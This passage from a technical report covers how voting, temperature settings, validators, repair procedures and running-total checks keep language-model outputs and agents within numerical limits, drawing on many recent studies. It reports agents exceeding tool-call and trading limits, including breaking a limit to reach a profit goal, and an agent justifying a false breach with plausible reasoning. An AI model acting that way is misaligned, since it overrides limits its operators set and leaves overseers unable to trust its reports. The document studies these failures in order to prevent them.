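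Repeated errors can also involve counting. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a majority vote over three Gemini answers to questions about videos. The vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary call. When Gemini was wrong, at least two of the three answers usually contained the same misreading, such as counting one thing twice because it appeared in two shots.

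Voting doesn't harm every model. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from a law school admission test, and a vote among five samples corrected 18 of its first answers without making any right answer wrong. On a newer set of 77 questions, voting didn't change the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1. When a model finds few questions hard, voting is less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it also has fewer errors to correct.

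### Checks with the same blind spots

Having the model check its drafts may not help much with hard requests. In the earlier redrawing example, the critic accepted 40% of the orders over the cap and left a violation rate of 4.5% when every request had a 10% risk. In the mix, the same critic leaves a rate of 7.3%, even with unlimited redrawing.

This assumes the critic is equally good on both kinds of request. If the confusing price list also misleads the critic, so that on hard requests it accepts 80% of the orders over the cap, the residual violation rate rises to 8.7%.

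Tan and colleagues found that models are worse at recognising the errors they repeat. They asked four models to judge their own answers, then calculated how often a model rated a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models averaged about 79% when the wrong answers varied between samples, but about 66% when the wrong answers were self-consistent. Self-critique was therefore less informative about the errors that sampling also fails to remove, though still better than guessing.

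Asking the same model to solve the problem again can also fail. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took a majority vote over 16 samples from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples 43% of the time, so in the other cases no method of choosing among them could have found it.

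They then drew eight more responses and replaced the original answer if at least five agreed on a different one. This rarely happened. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on any answer. Having the same model write programs to solve the questions worked better. When six matching results were required to replace an answer, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and did not overturn any correct ones.

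A critic model from another company can catch some of the errors that a model repeats across samples, but its own mistakes are not fully independent of the first model's. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap is probably this low partly because the Llama model is much larger and makes fewer errors overall. In a check he describes as exploratory, Ding found that the confident errors of GPT models and two smaller Claude models overlapped more than chance would produce.

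### Temperature zero

At any temperature above zero, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance of being sampled, including tokens that lead to violations. Some decoders exclude very unlikely tokens, but a token that leads to a violation may be likely enough to remain. In tests with unsafe prompts, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* found that failures became more common as the temperature rose but still occurred at conservative settings.

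Setting the temperature to zero makes the output repeatable, or nearly so, but the repeated output may be one that breaks the limit. If a single token determines whether the model chooses the $480 or the $600 order, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the violation rate on easy requests from 2% to 0.04% but raises it on hard requests from 82% to 95%. The average violation rate is then 9.6%, the same as with a vote of five. At temperature zero, it is 10%, and the violations occur on the same requests every time.

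Experiments confirm that greedy decoding doesn't ensure compliance. In *From Associations to Activations*, the eight models broke the rules in 3.1% to 37.7% of their answers on a deterministic first pass. The small models that Yang and colleagues tested answered only 10% to 39% of maths questions correctly with greedy decoding, depending on the model and the test.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the prompt doesn't state this constraint. Six models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, at average odds from about 9 to 1 up to roughly a million to 1. One sample in ten would still be right at 9 to 1, but repeated sampling is practically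 useless at a million to 1. The models had to answer immediately, and reasoning first might have changed these odds.

When a model does reason first, the important variation between samples often arises in that reasoning. Bahuguna examined samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the majority on multiple-choice science questions. In the typical dissenting sample, the odds in favor of the chosen letter were hundreds of millions to one by the time the model wrote its answer. The reasoning had already determined the answer, so lowering the temperature for the final token alone would have changed almost nothing.

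### Rates that change

A measured violation rate applies to the model and prompts tested. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes how a more explicit prompt can make a model less likely to meet a product's requirements, and the failures included wrong counts. It used only one output per case and condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues provide a stronger example, in which they drew seven samples for each prompt. They told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable. This barely affected its answers when a hidden constraint applied, but when there was no constraint, it made the model 31 percentage points more likely to act as if there were one. A developer who tested only questions with a hidden constraint would have missed this change.

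Compressing a model can also change its behaviour. When Yang and colleagues stored the same small models at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision, accuracy fell by 5.5 to 27 percentage points. Behaviour can also change between model versions, as in Vasileva's tests, where GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2.

There is less evidence on the effect of context length alone, because the tests by Vasileva, Eliav and Kruthof mostly added new rules or requests along with the extra text.

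Changing the prompt can also make a hard request easier. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts to produce data in a required structure, but with a repair loop it completed 142 of 166 runs, at about nine attempts per completed run. Sampling again from the original prompt would probably have achieved very little, since 475 failures in a row imply a success rate close to zero.

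### How small rates accumulate

Even a very low violation rate produces violations at scale. If each output has an independent probability p of breaking the limit, the expected number of violations in N outputs is N·p, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a rate of 0.1%:

| Outputs | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
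| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 outputs below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

The expected number of violations doesn't depend on whether they are independent, but the chance of at least one does. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 has a price list that always leads to an order over the cap, and the others never do. The average violation rate across suppliers is still 0.1%. But an office that sends all 10,000 orders to one randomly chosen supplier has a 99.9% chance of no violations and a 0.1% chance of 10,000.

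For many uses, ten violations in 10,000 outputs are acceptable. If an order slightly over the cap costs $50 to correct, ten cost $500, which may be less than the cost of preventing them. Offices already have ways to handle purchasing errors, because people make them too. A summary of 203 words instead of 200 may do no harm. The same rate would be unacceptable for drug doses or irreversible payments.

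Some models already rarely violate simple requirements. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) asked models to generate random samples and redrew any output that was unreadable or outside the allowed range of values. In tasks based on real-world quantities, GPT-5.4 needed a redraw in 0.0% of calls, compared with 68.6% for Llama 3.2 1B. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a capable model, needed one in 10.9% of calls in a category with text and code, so a low rate on one task does not reliably predict a low rate on another.

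Accepting a small violation rate is reasonable if the rate is also stable and known. A developer has to measure it on the prompts the system will actually receive, and measure it again when the prompt or the model changes. The developer also has to check for groups of requests with much higher rates, because a 0.1% average across the office may be acceptable while the rate at the branch that buys from the supplier with the confusing price list is too high.

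## What changes when a program checks each sample?

If a validator correctly checks every draft, the system never returns a draft that breaks the limit. The risk now is that it finds no compliant draft and has to use its fallback.

### The loop

For the purchase-order assistant and its $500 cap, the loop works like this:

1. Sample a draft order from the model.
2. Parse the draft, which means extracting the items and quantities from the text. Reject the draft if this fails.
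3. Look up each price in the supplier's price list, multiply it by the quantity and add up the results.
4. Return the order if the total is at most $500.
5. Otherwise, draw another draft, either from the original prompt or with a message such as "The total is $600, which is $100 over the cap."
6. After N failed drafts, use the fallback, such as passing the request to a member of staff.

If each draft for a request independently breaks the cap with probability v, all N drafts break it with probability v^N. The table applies this formula to a case where every request has a 10% risk and to the earlier mix of easy requests (2% risk) and hard ones (82%).

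| Maximum drafts | Every request at 10% | Mix: average | Mix: hard requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

These are the shares of requests that end in the fallback. In the mix, a majority vote over five samples places an order over the cap for 9.6% of requests. A validator with up to five drafts places no orders over the cap and sends 3.7% of requests to staff. It also needs only about 1.3 drafts per request on average, instead of five, because it stops at the first compliant draft.

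More drafts help on hard requests here, whereas they made the vote worse, because the validator needs only one compliant draft and not a majority. But the number needed can be large. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, give the formula for independent drafts. If a draft complies with probability p, keeping the chance of finding none at or below δ takes

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

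For δ = 1%, this gives 2 drafts when p is 90%, 24 when p is 18% (the hard requests), and 459 when p is 1%. If the model never produces a compliant draft, no number of drafts is enough.

Telling the model what was wrong can help on such requests because it changes the prompt, and so the probability of a compliant draft. A model that misreads a price list will probably misread it again in a fresh draft, but may correct the order once the prompt includes the right total. But in tests by Ferraz and colleagues, Mistral 7B fixed only about half of its non-compliant answers, even with feedback from a program on what was wrong.

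### A 75-word limit in practice

One of the clearest real examples is an entry in ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition for research teams building systems that answer patients' questions from their hospital records. Answers could have at most 75 words and had to be based on specific sentences in the clinical notes. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry, which used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

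The program checked each answer's word count, citations and format. If it found an error, the model received its previous answer with a message naming the error and tried again, up to five times. The results combine 40 experiments on the same two sets of questions.

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 20 | 47 |
| Cases over all experiments | 701 | 470 |
| First attempt met all requirements | 85.9% | 64.3% |
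| Met all requirements after corrections | 100% | 100% |
| Word-count violations as a share of logged errors | 75.2% | 94.9% |

On the test set, the word limit seems to account for every failed first attempt. Of the 177 errors the program logged, 168 (94.9%) involved the word limit, and the same number of first attempts failed (35.7% of 470).

Arvan and colleagues attribute the lower first-attempt rate on the test set to longer notes and new types of question. The prompt for candidate answers also set a target of 70 to 75 words, very close to the validator's 75-word limit. Final answers on the development set averaged 72.7 words, so a small miscount was enough to exceed the limit. A 60-word target with the same limit would probably have reduced the number of retries, but the answers would have left out some content.

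It is unclear how much the exact feedback contributed, because the experiments did not include redrawing without it. If every attempt on the test set had an independent 35.7% chance of failing, five attempts without feedback would leave about 3 of the 470 cases without a compliant answer. If some questions were harder than others, as seems likely, plain redrawing would leave more. Reaching 100% suggests that the feedback helped, but isn't strong evidence. The 470 cases also cover only 47 questions, so the test could easily have missed a rare kind of question on which every attempt fails.

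The 100% figure apparently leaves out refusals. In eight cases, all with sensitive clinical content, the model refused to answer and returned text that the program couldn't parse. Correction prompts didn't resolve these cases, although the system could sometimes use another candidate answer. In 11 other cases, the service's content filter returned nothing, and retrying usually worked. A hospital using this system would still need a fallback for questions the model refuses.

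*A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the same system, argues that 64.3% is "the real number" because the 100% describes the loop rather than the model. That is a fair point when comparing models, but the answers patients receive matter more when deciding whether to deploy the whole system. The first-attempt rate is still relevant to that decision because it affects how many calls the system makes and how often it runs out of attempts.

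### When redrawing isn't enough

Liu and colleagues tested language models on seven planning problems, including delivery routing and job scheduling. One model, LLMCoSolver, was specially trained for such problems. With one sample, it gave valid answers in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. With eight samples, it reached 100% on six of the seven problems.

The remaining problem was to select as many points in a network as possible without selecting two that are connected. Eight samples raised the share of valid answers only from 83% to 94%. If all cases had been equally hard, almost none would have failed eight times in a row, so the remaining 6% must have been mostly cases that the model nearly always got wrong. The network problem has no numerical limit. On the routing problem in which each vehicle has a maximum load, eight samples raised the share of valid answers from 80%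 to 100%.

Redrawing can fail on large problems even when each attempt gets exact feedback. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) tested o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on problems that require a long list of numbers. In one, the model divides a power budget among K radio channels to get the highest total data rate. The amounts can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed 0.4 × K. A program checked the format, the length of the list and the total. Its messages stated the error, for example by giving the total the model had allocated and the budget. There were 30 cases at each problem size.

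With one attempt, o4-mini gave a valid answer in about half of cases at 90 channels. With feedback and up to five attempts, its success rate stayed above half up to 130 channels. Gemini's success rate stayed above half up to about 170 channels with one attempt, and was above 90% at 200 channels with up to five. These comparisons can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts.

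Gemini did much worse on a problem with an equation constraint. It had to find the point closest to a given target while meeting the equation to within 0.001 and staying within another limit. With up to five attempts, it gave a valid answer in 93.3% of cases with 30 variables but only 13.3% with 60. If every attempt with 60 variables had the same independent chance of success, Gemini would need about 160 attempts for a 99% chance of a valid answer.

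On smaller versions of the power problem, the models often exceeded the budget slightly. In two examples with a budget of 60, o4-mini allocated 60.4482 and Gemini 60.0105, and both allocations were otherwise close to the best possible one. At larger sizes, the most common error was a list with too many or too few numbers. The program could report this error exactly, but the model then had to rewrite the whole list, with the same risk of getting the length wrong.

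### Repairing a draft

A program can sometimes correct a draft instead of having the model generate another. Gemini's allocation totaled 60.0105, and multiplying every amount by 60/60.0105 would bring it within the budget of 60 while hardly changing the plan.

Liu and colleagues built a system, FALCON, around such a repair step. For each type of problem, they wrote a procedure that turns any invalid answer into a valid one. For example, if a vehicle carries too much, the procedure splits its route. If an answer selects two connected points, the procedure removes the one with more connections. FALCON's answers were 100% valid on all seven problems, even with one sample.

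Three properties define a repair procedure R. For a draft x, s(x) is the size of its violation, which is zero if the draft is valid.

- R(x) is always valid.
- R(x) = x if the draft is already valid.
- The distance between R(x) and x is at most α · s(x), for some constant α.

If moving an answer by one unit of distance changes its cost by at most L, then

cost of R(x) ≤ cost of x + L · α · s(x)

so small violations are cheap to repair. The guarantee of validity follows directly from the first property, which means that it depends entirely on whether the repair code really has that property.

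Without the repair step, FALCON's share of valid answers fell to 85% on the routing problem with maximum loads, although it drew at least eight samples per case and LLMCoSolver reached 100% with eight. One possible reason is that FALCON returns the shortest route it drafts, and a route that overloads a vehicle can be shorter than any valid route. A system that picks the best-scoring draft without checking it first may therefore tend to pick invalid drafts.

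For the purchase-order assistant, a repair program could remove lamps until the total is at most $500. A $600 order for five lamps would become a $480 order for four. This always satisfies the cap, because an empty order costs nothing, but it fails if the office needs at least five lamps. Cutting a clinical answer after its 75th word satisfies the word limit, but it could remove a warning at the end.

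General-purpose repair methods offer less certainty. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a search method that changes one variable at a time to reduce violations. They tested it on fitting a network onto the wiring of a quantum chip and on graph colouring with three colours. Starting from the answers of a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters, the search found a valid solution within 30 seconds for 91.4% of solvable chip problems and 98.6% of solvable colouring problems. Starting from random answers, it found one for 87.2% and 95.0%, so the search accounted for most of the success.

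### When no compliant answer exists

Suppose the office needs exactly five lamps at $120 each and the cap is still $500. No order can satisfy both requirements, so the validator rejects every draft and the loop ends in the fallback. But repeated rejections don't prove that a request is impossible. In the mix, five drafts in a row fail on 37% of the hard requests, even though each draft has an 18% chance of complying. After N failures, it would therefore be accurate to tell staff that no compliant order was found, but not that none exists.

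Asking the model whether a solution exists is unreliable. About half of the problems that Wang and colleagues used have no solution. On the colouring problems, GPT-5.2 correctly classified 99.8% of the unsolvable cases but only 5.9% of the solvable ones, mainly because it classified almost every problem as unsolvable.

Their own model either writes out a solution or states that none exists. The system draws eight samples, and a program checks each proposed solution. The system returns the best valid solution if there is one. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote on whether a solution exists. The table shows the results.

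| | Chip problem | Colouring problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a solution exists | 99.9% | 89.2% |
| Valid solution among eight samples (solvable cases) | 23.4% | 6.8% |
| Valid solution from one sample (solvable cases) | 11.2% | 2.3% |

So the system was usually right that a solution existed but rarely produced one. In more than three-quarters of the solvable chip problems, its correct answer depended on the vote rather than on a checked solution. If all the solvable chip problems had been equally hard, eight samples would have included a valid solution for 61% of them.

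A program can sometimes prove that no answer exists. For the lamps, it only has to calculate that 5 × $120 is more than $500, which it can do before calling the model. On harder problems, a proof may take too long. Within 60 seconds, the optimisation program Gurobi proved only 17.2% of the unsolvable chip problems impossible.

A useful fallback shows a person which requirements conflict. *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives an example from car design. A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain reduces its view to 30 metres. To be able to stop within that distance, it must slow to 55 km/h or less within five seconds. To avoid being hit from behind, it must not brake harder than 2 m/s², so after five seconds it will still be travelling at 84 km/h or more.

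GPT-4o reported the conflict in none of 30 runs, but in 27 of 30 when the prompt included a hint to check for a paradox. In Zhang's system, a program checks each proposed speed and reports the exact limit it broke, and another model turns this into advice for the next attempt. The system caps the number of attempts. Using the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it reported the conflict in all 30 runs. It then offered a person three options: hand control to the driver, allow harder braking of 3.6 m/s² so that 55 km/h becomes possible, or fit better sensors.

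A system that gave up on everything would also have scored 30 out of 30, so Zhang ran a solvable version in which visibility is 90 metres. The system found a valid speed on the first attempt in all 20 runs, so the test doesn't show how often it would wrongly give up on a hard but solvable request. It could do so, because a model's interpretation of the errors helps determine when the system declares a conflict.

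Feedback can also make a model alternate between breaking two limits, because each correction that meets one limit breaks the other. Zhang's system tries to prevent this by marking the parts that have passed as read-only in the next prompt. For example, if an order already has the right number of chairs, the next draft may change only the lamps. Locking the number of chairs could make a solvable request harder if the only order that meets every limit has fewer chairs.

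### What the validator can't catch

A validator can approve a violation if either the numbers it receives or the limit it was given is wrong.

An output that can't be parsed causes little harm, because the program notices the failure and asks for another draft. A draft that the program parses incorrectly is more dangerous. It might read "1,200" as 1, or take a quantity of 4 from a table when the text below says 5. Suppose the parser makes one in every 100 orders over the cap look compliant. On the hard requests, where 82% of drafts exceed the cap, the redrawing formula from the discussion of self-critique gives

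0.82 × 0.01 / (0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18) ≈ 4.4%

so 4.4% of the orders that the system returns would still exceed the cap. Redrawing makes a rare parsing error matter more, because the loop keeps going until a draft passes.

Wrong prices have a similar effect. If the validator takes prices from the draft, it can approve five $120 lamps because the draft lists them at $96 each. Looking up the prices in the supplier's list avoids this, but the list may be out of date or leave out delivery charges. Every draft for the same item will then have the same error, so redrawing won't reveal it.

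The limit can also be wrong. If someone enters the $500 cap as $5,000, the validator will approve almost every order. Zhang warns that a system built to satisfy its rules will satisfy a flawed rule just as reliably. He recommends testing each validator on examples known to be valid or invalid before using it. Here, a $501 order that should fail would pass, exposing the extra zero.

This kind of mistake is more likely when a model writes the validator. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether outputs follow arbitrary instructions. A model extracts the constraints from the prompt and decides which ones code can check, such as a word count, and which require judgement, such as a positive tone. It then writes a Python program for each constraint that code can check. If a program crashes, the model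 tries to fix it, up to three times by default. If the program still crashes, a model judges the constraint instead.

This process would not catch a program that runs without errors but tests for the wrong number. The automatically generated code that Peng and colleagues tested was right on only 60.6% of pairs, far below what a correct word counter would achieve. For a fixed limit such as the $500 cap, a developer can write and test the check once. Su and colleagues also let users supply their own checking programs.

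An answer can pass a correct validator and still be bad. For example, an empty order meets the $500 cap. A developer can add a check for a minimum number of items, but some requirements are hard to turn into code. Arvan and colleagues compared their model's final answers on the 20 development questions with answers written by clinicians. The answers were similar in length, but the model's had a reading grade level of 13.9, compared with 10.7 for the clinicians'. The program didn't check readability, so difficult wording never triggered a correction.

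*A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries* reports a later test in which the model wrote an answer without a length limit, rewrote it in a clinician's style and only then shortened it to 75 words. This took 9.5 times as long and lowered the reading level to 12.5, still almost two grades above the clinicians' answers.

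## Do these methods work for agents under a running limit?

Choosing among several candidate actions can make an agent's next step more likely to comply, but this depends on an accurate running total. In recent tests, agents often exceeded limits on tool calls and investment size. The most reliable remedy is code that keeps the total and blocks any action that would exceed the limit. Only one of the studies below tested drawing several candidates before an action, and most of its rules were not numerical.

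### What changes over many steps

Suppose the purchase-order assistant has spent $4,200 of its $5,000 monthly budget when two branches ask for desk lamps. It drafts a $480 order for each branch. Each order is under the $500 cap and fits within the remaining $800, but together they cost $960, so placing both would bring the month's spending to $5,160, which is $160 over budget.

A validator that compares each order with the original balance approves both. To catch the problem, it has to record the first order before it checks the second. If S is the amount already spent and B is the budget, an order that costs c may go ahead only if

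S + c ≤ B

After the first order, S is $4,680, which leaves $320 and rules out another order for $480.

The calculation is no harder than checking a single order, but S has to be right at every step. If the assistant mistakenly records the first order as $48, it will calculate that $752 is left. Every later draft will start from that figure, so a majority vote is unlikely to remove the error.

The assistant also can't redraw an action it has already taken. Discarding a draft wastes only some computation, but a supplier may refuse to cancel an order. All the sampling and checking therefore has to happen before the action, when its exact cost may still be unknown. For example, a delivery charge might appear only on the invoice.

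An order can also fit the current balance but leave too little for a later expense. Suppose the office must pay a $400 repair bill before the end of the month. An order for $480 fits within the $800 but leaves only $320, so the assistant will have to exceed the budget or leave the bill unpaid. Drawing more candidates doesn't help if the validator compares each one with the full $800 instead of the $400 that remains after setting aside money for the bill.

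Finally, sampling can itself use up the budget an agent must stay within. Drafting five orders spends none of the office's $5,000, but many running limits apply to the model's own calls or fees. An agent limited to 100 model calls can finish a 20-step task with one call per step. Voting over five samples at each step uses all 100 calls and leaves none for retries, and voting over seven runs out during the fifteenth step. A developer could save the extra samples for steps where a mistake would be serious.

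### Limits on tool calls

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks in which an agent answers questions by calling tools. On average, each task had about nine tools and seven types of constraint. Three of the possible types were running limits on rounds of interaction, total tool calls, and calls to particular tools. Others covered, for example, the order of calls or the format of the final answer. A program checked every step and reported any violation to the agent.

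The limits were achievable in principle, because Ye and colleagues built them around a correct solution that another model had found with extra help, and people then checked every task for contradictions.

Every model still broke at least one constraint in more than half the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. These rates combine numerical limits with other rules, so they don't measure how often agents exceeded a numerical limit. Of the three running limits, models broke the one on total tool calls most often. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards models for eventually completing a task, even by trial and error, and gives them little reason to make fewer calls.

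Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before acting, did not reliably help. It made GPT-5.1 less likely to exceed the limits on particular tools but more likely to exceed the limit on total calls. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more. Measuring only one of these limits could therefore mislead a developer about the other.

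The agents could correct their mistakes after the program reported them, which resembles self-critique with a reliable critic. The table shows how many tasks four of the models completed in thinking mode, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Completed with no violation | Completed, including runs with corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
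| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, the highest rate of any model, and o3 corrected only 18.6%. Feedback more than doubled the number of tasks that Claude completed. Claude still failed about two-thirds of the tasks, although some of those failures may have been wrong answers rather than broken constraints.

Thinking mode had mixed effects on correction too. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus corrected noticeably more errors with it. The other models did not improve, and some got worse, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to justify a mistaken approach.

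An agent that exceeds a length limit can shorten its answer, but one that exceeds a limit on tool calls can't take a call back. In these tests, the surrounding code ignored calls beyond the total limit, so the agent attempted these calls but they never ran. Without that code, they would have run.

### Limits on what an agent holds

A limit on investments is harder to track because market prices can change the total between actions. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated trading accounts of $10,000 and ran them at live market prices for about 30 days. The agents made decisions every four hours and kept their holdings between decisions.

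In one version of the test, the prompt listed hard rules and softer preferences. One hard rule limited any single order to 20% of the account's value. Another limited the holding in any single asset to 15%, or $1,500 in a $10,000 account. If an agent already holds $900 of a share and buys another $1,000, the new order alone is within both limits. But the total holding rises to $1,900, or 19% of the account, which exceeds the 15% limit.

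A program later checked every round of decisions against the hard rules:

| Model | Rounds that broke at least one hard rule |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.7% |

GPT-5.4 broke the single-asset limit 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max broke it 36 times, so this rule probably accounts for most of their failures.

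Zhao and colleagues found that the agents usually remembered the rule but made mistakes when combining their existing holdings, the new order and price changes. For example, they could overlook part of what they already owned when deciding how much more to buy. They also sometimes treated the 15% limit as a target. If an agent fills a position to 14.8%, a 3% rise in that asset, with all other prices unchanged, takes it over the limit to about 15.2%.

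Repeated sampling might remove some of the calculation errors, but it would do little about the habit of aiming for the limit.

DeepSeek-V3.2 once made the opposite mistake and reported a breach that had not happened. On April 19, it stated that two cryptocurrencies, ether and SOL, made up 15.10% and 15.43% of its account. It then sold $61.88 of ether and $96.76 of SOL to bring each back under 15%. The checking program found that the account had not broken any hard rule. The sales were unnecessary but did no serious harm.

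In explaining those sales, the agent cited the right rule, ranked the rules correctly by priority and described how each sale would fix the breach. In another round, the same model met every rule without mentioning any of them. A critic that reads only the agent's explanation could therefore approve a decision based on false holdings, or reject one that complies.

Even a correct calculation fails if the data is out of date. In another version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and then checked its account, which had not yet updated. The agent took this as a delay in execution and repeated the trade several times. Zhao and colleagues excluded the run and fixed the fault in their platform. A validator that read the same account data could have approved every repeat. To catch them, it would have needed to record each order as soon as the agent sent it.

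### Budget overruns in practice

Budget overruns also occur outside experiments. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, involving 21 frameworks for building agents, and quotes a public GitHub report for each. Retrying a failed call may cost only a few cents, but Khan notes that a retry loop can run up thousands of dollars before anyone sees it.

A second person independently classified the reports and mostly agreed with Khan on which were confirmed incidents (chance-corrected agreement 0.84). They agreed much less on the mechanism behind each overrun (0.44), so the catalogue is better evidence that overruns happen than of what usually causes them.

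Khan's list also can't show how common overruns are, because he searched for them and did not count the agents that stayed within budget. He lists another 47 entries separately because most describe missing budget controls or requests for new ones rather than confirmed overruns.

Some incidents had little to do with the model's judgement. In 11 of them, several agents drew on the same budget at once without proper coordination. The two lamp orders show how this can happen. If two copies of the assistant each read a balance of $800 before either records its order, both will conclude that $480 is affordable. Sampling more drafts from each copy wouldn't help, because every draft would be correct given the balance the copy had read.

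### Choosing among candidates before an action

The closest test of sampling for agents is in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026). The paper presents TRAC, a system that monitors an agent's actions and checks them against rules about sequences of events, such as that package 2 should be delivered before package 1. The rules for delivery tasks also include a very simple running limit, under which the agent may load certain packages into a truck at most once.

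TRAC first translates each action into statements that are true or false, such as "package 1 is loaded". A program then works out what each rule still requires. For example, after the agent has loaded package 1 once, the remaining requirement is that it must never load that package again.

To anticipate violations, the system samples possible continuations from the model and estimates the chance that the agent will break a rule within the next three steps. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

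- **Resampling:** The model generates five candidate outputs, and the system picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder:** The system adds the rule at risk to the prompt and tells the model to double-check.
- **Substitution:** Another copy of the model, which has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task, chooses the action.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in simulated environments for delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments. A program with access to the true state of the environment counted the violations. They report lower violation rates overall, and every pairing of model and environment improved under at least one intervention. They found no significant loss in task performance, which they measured by packages delivered or progress on the task.

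This supports intervening before an action, but it is weaker evidence for resampling in particular. If the four conditions differed only by chance, at least one of the three interventions would still beat the baseline 75% of the time in any given pairing. Improvement in every pairing is harder to explain by chance, but the reminder or the substitute model could account for some of it.

The size of the reduction may not carry over to stronger models either. Alamdari and colleagues deliberately chose models that could attempt the tasks but still broke rules fairly often.

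Two features of the method also limit its use for budgets. The resampling step returns the best of five candidates even if all five break a rule, so it doesn't enforce a limit unless the developer adds a fallback. The simulated continuations contain only the model's own outputs, so they would not include new information from the environment, such as a supplier telling the purchase-order assistant that delivery costs an extra $40.

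TRAC's rules also work on true-or-false statements rather than sums. To apply TRAC to the $5,000 budget, a developer would need separate code to add up the orders and report whether the next one would exceed the limit. That code can block the order directly, without TRAC.

Looking ahead also requires many more model calls. If the predictor samples five continuations of three steps each, it makes 15 extra calls before a single action. The task scores in these environments did not penalize those calls, but they would use up part of an agent's limited token budget.

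Alamdari and colleagues found that models are unreliable when asked to read an agent's history and judge whether it has followed the rules. In one test, models read a log and judged whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models became less accurate when the events were about ten steps apart, and fell to near chance as the gap grew. The strongest models did well on this test, but with more complex rules they too became less accurate as the gap grew. An agent that works out its spending by rereading a long log faces a similar problem, although the test involved order rather than addition.

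### Giving the agent a balance or training it to save

The trading tests suggest that giving an agent raw information, such as how much of its budget remains, is not enough to keep it within a limit. The prompt listed the agents' holdings and current prices in every round, and the agents could look up both again, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max broke a hard rule in about a third or more of their rounds.

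Giving the agent its remaining limit would probably be more useful than giving it the data needed to calculate that limit. For example, a program could show the agent the message "You can buy at most $600 more of this share." The agent would then only have to compare two numbers. This resembles the visible countdown that helped models write texts of an exact length, except that a program would do the counting.

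To measure the effect of a message that includes the agent's balance, a researcher would need to compare it with a message of similar length and tone that leaves the balance out. Otherwise, any drop in spending might come from the reminder to be careful rather than from the figure itself.

A correct balance also doesn't remove a competing goal. The trading prompt described the hard rules as boundaries the agent could not cross, but it also included the line "Profit is your primary mission". The earlier tests with wages and investments showed that an agent may break a limit to reach a target even when it can state the limit.

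Training could address the cause that Ye and colleagues suspect, which is that models learn to finish tasks without regard to the number of calls. A developer could reward the agent for completing a task and subtract a penalty for calls over the limit:

reward = 1 if the task is complete (0 otherwise) − λ · max(0, n − L)

where n is the number of calls, L is the limit and λ is the penalty for each extra call. With a penalty of 0.05, an extra call is worthwhile to the agent whenever it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A larger penalty makes overruns less attractive, but it may also teach the agent to give up when one of its permitted calls fails.

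A well-designed reward should make overruns less common, but it can't rule them out. The agent may also meet tasks harder than those in training, where it is more likely to exceed the limit. Training and balance messages could still help alongside code that enforces the limit, because an agent that plans for its budget is less likely to run out halfway through a task.

### Blocking an action that exceeds the limit

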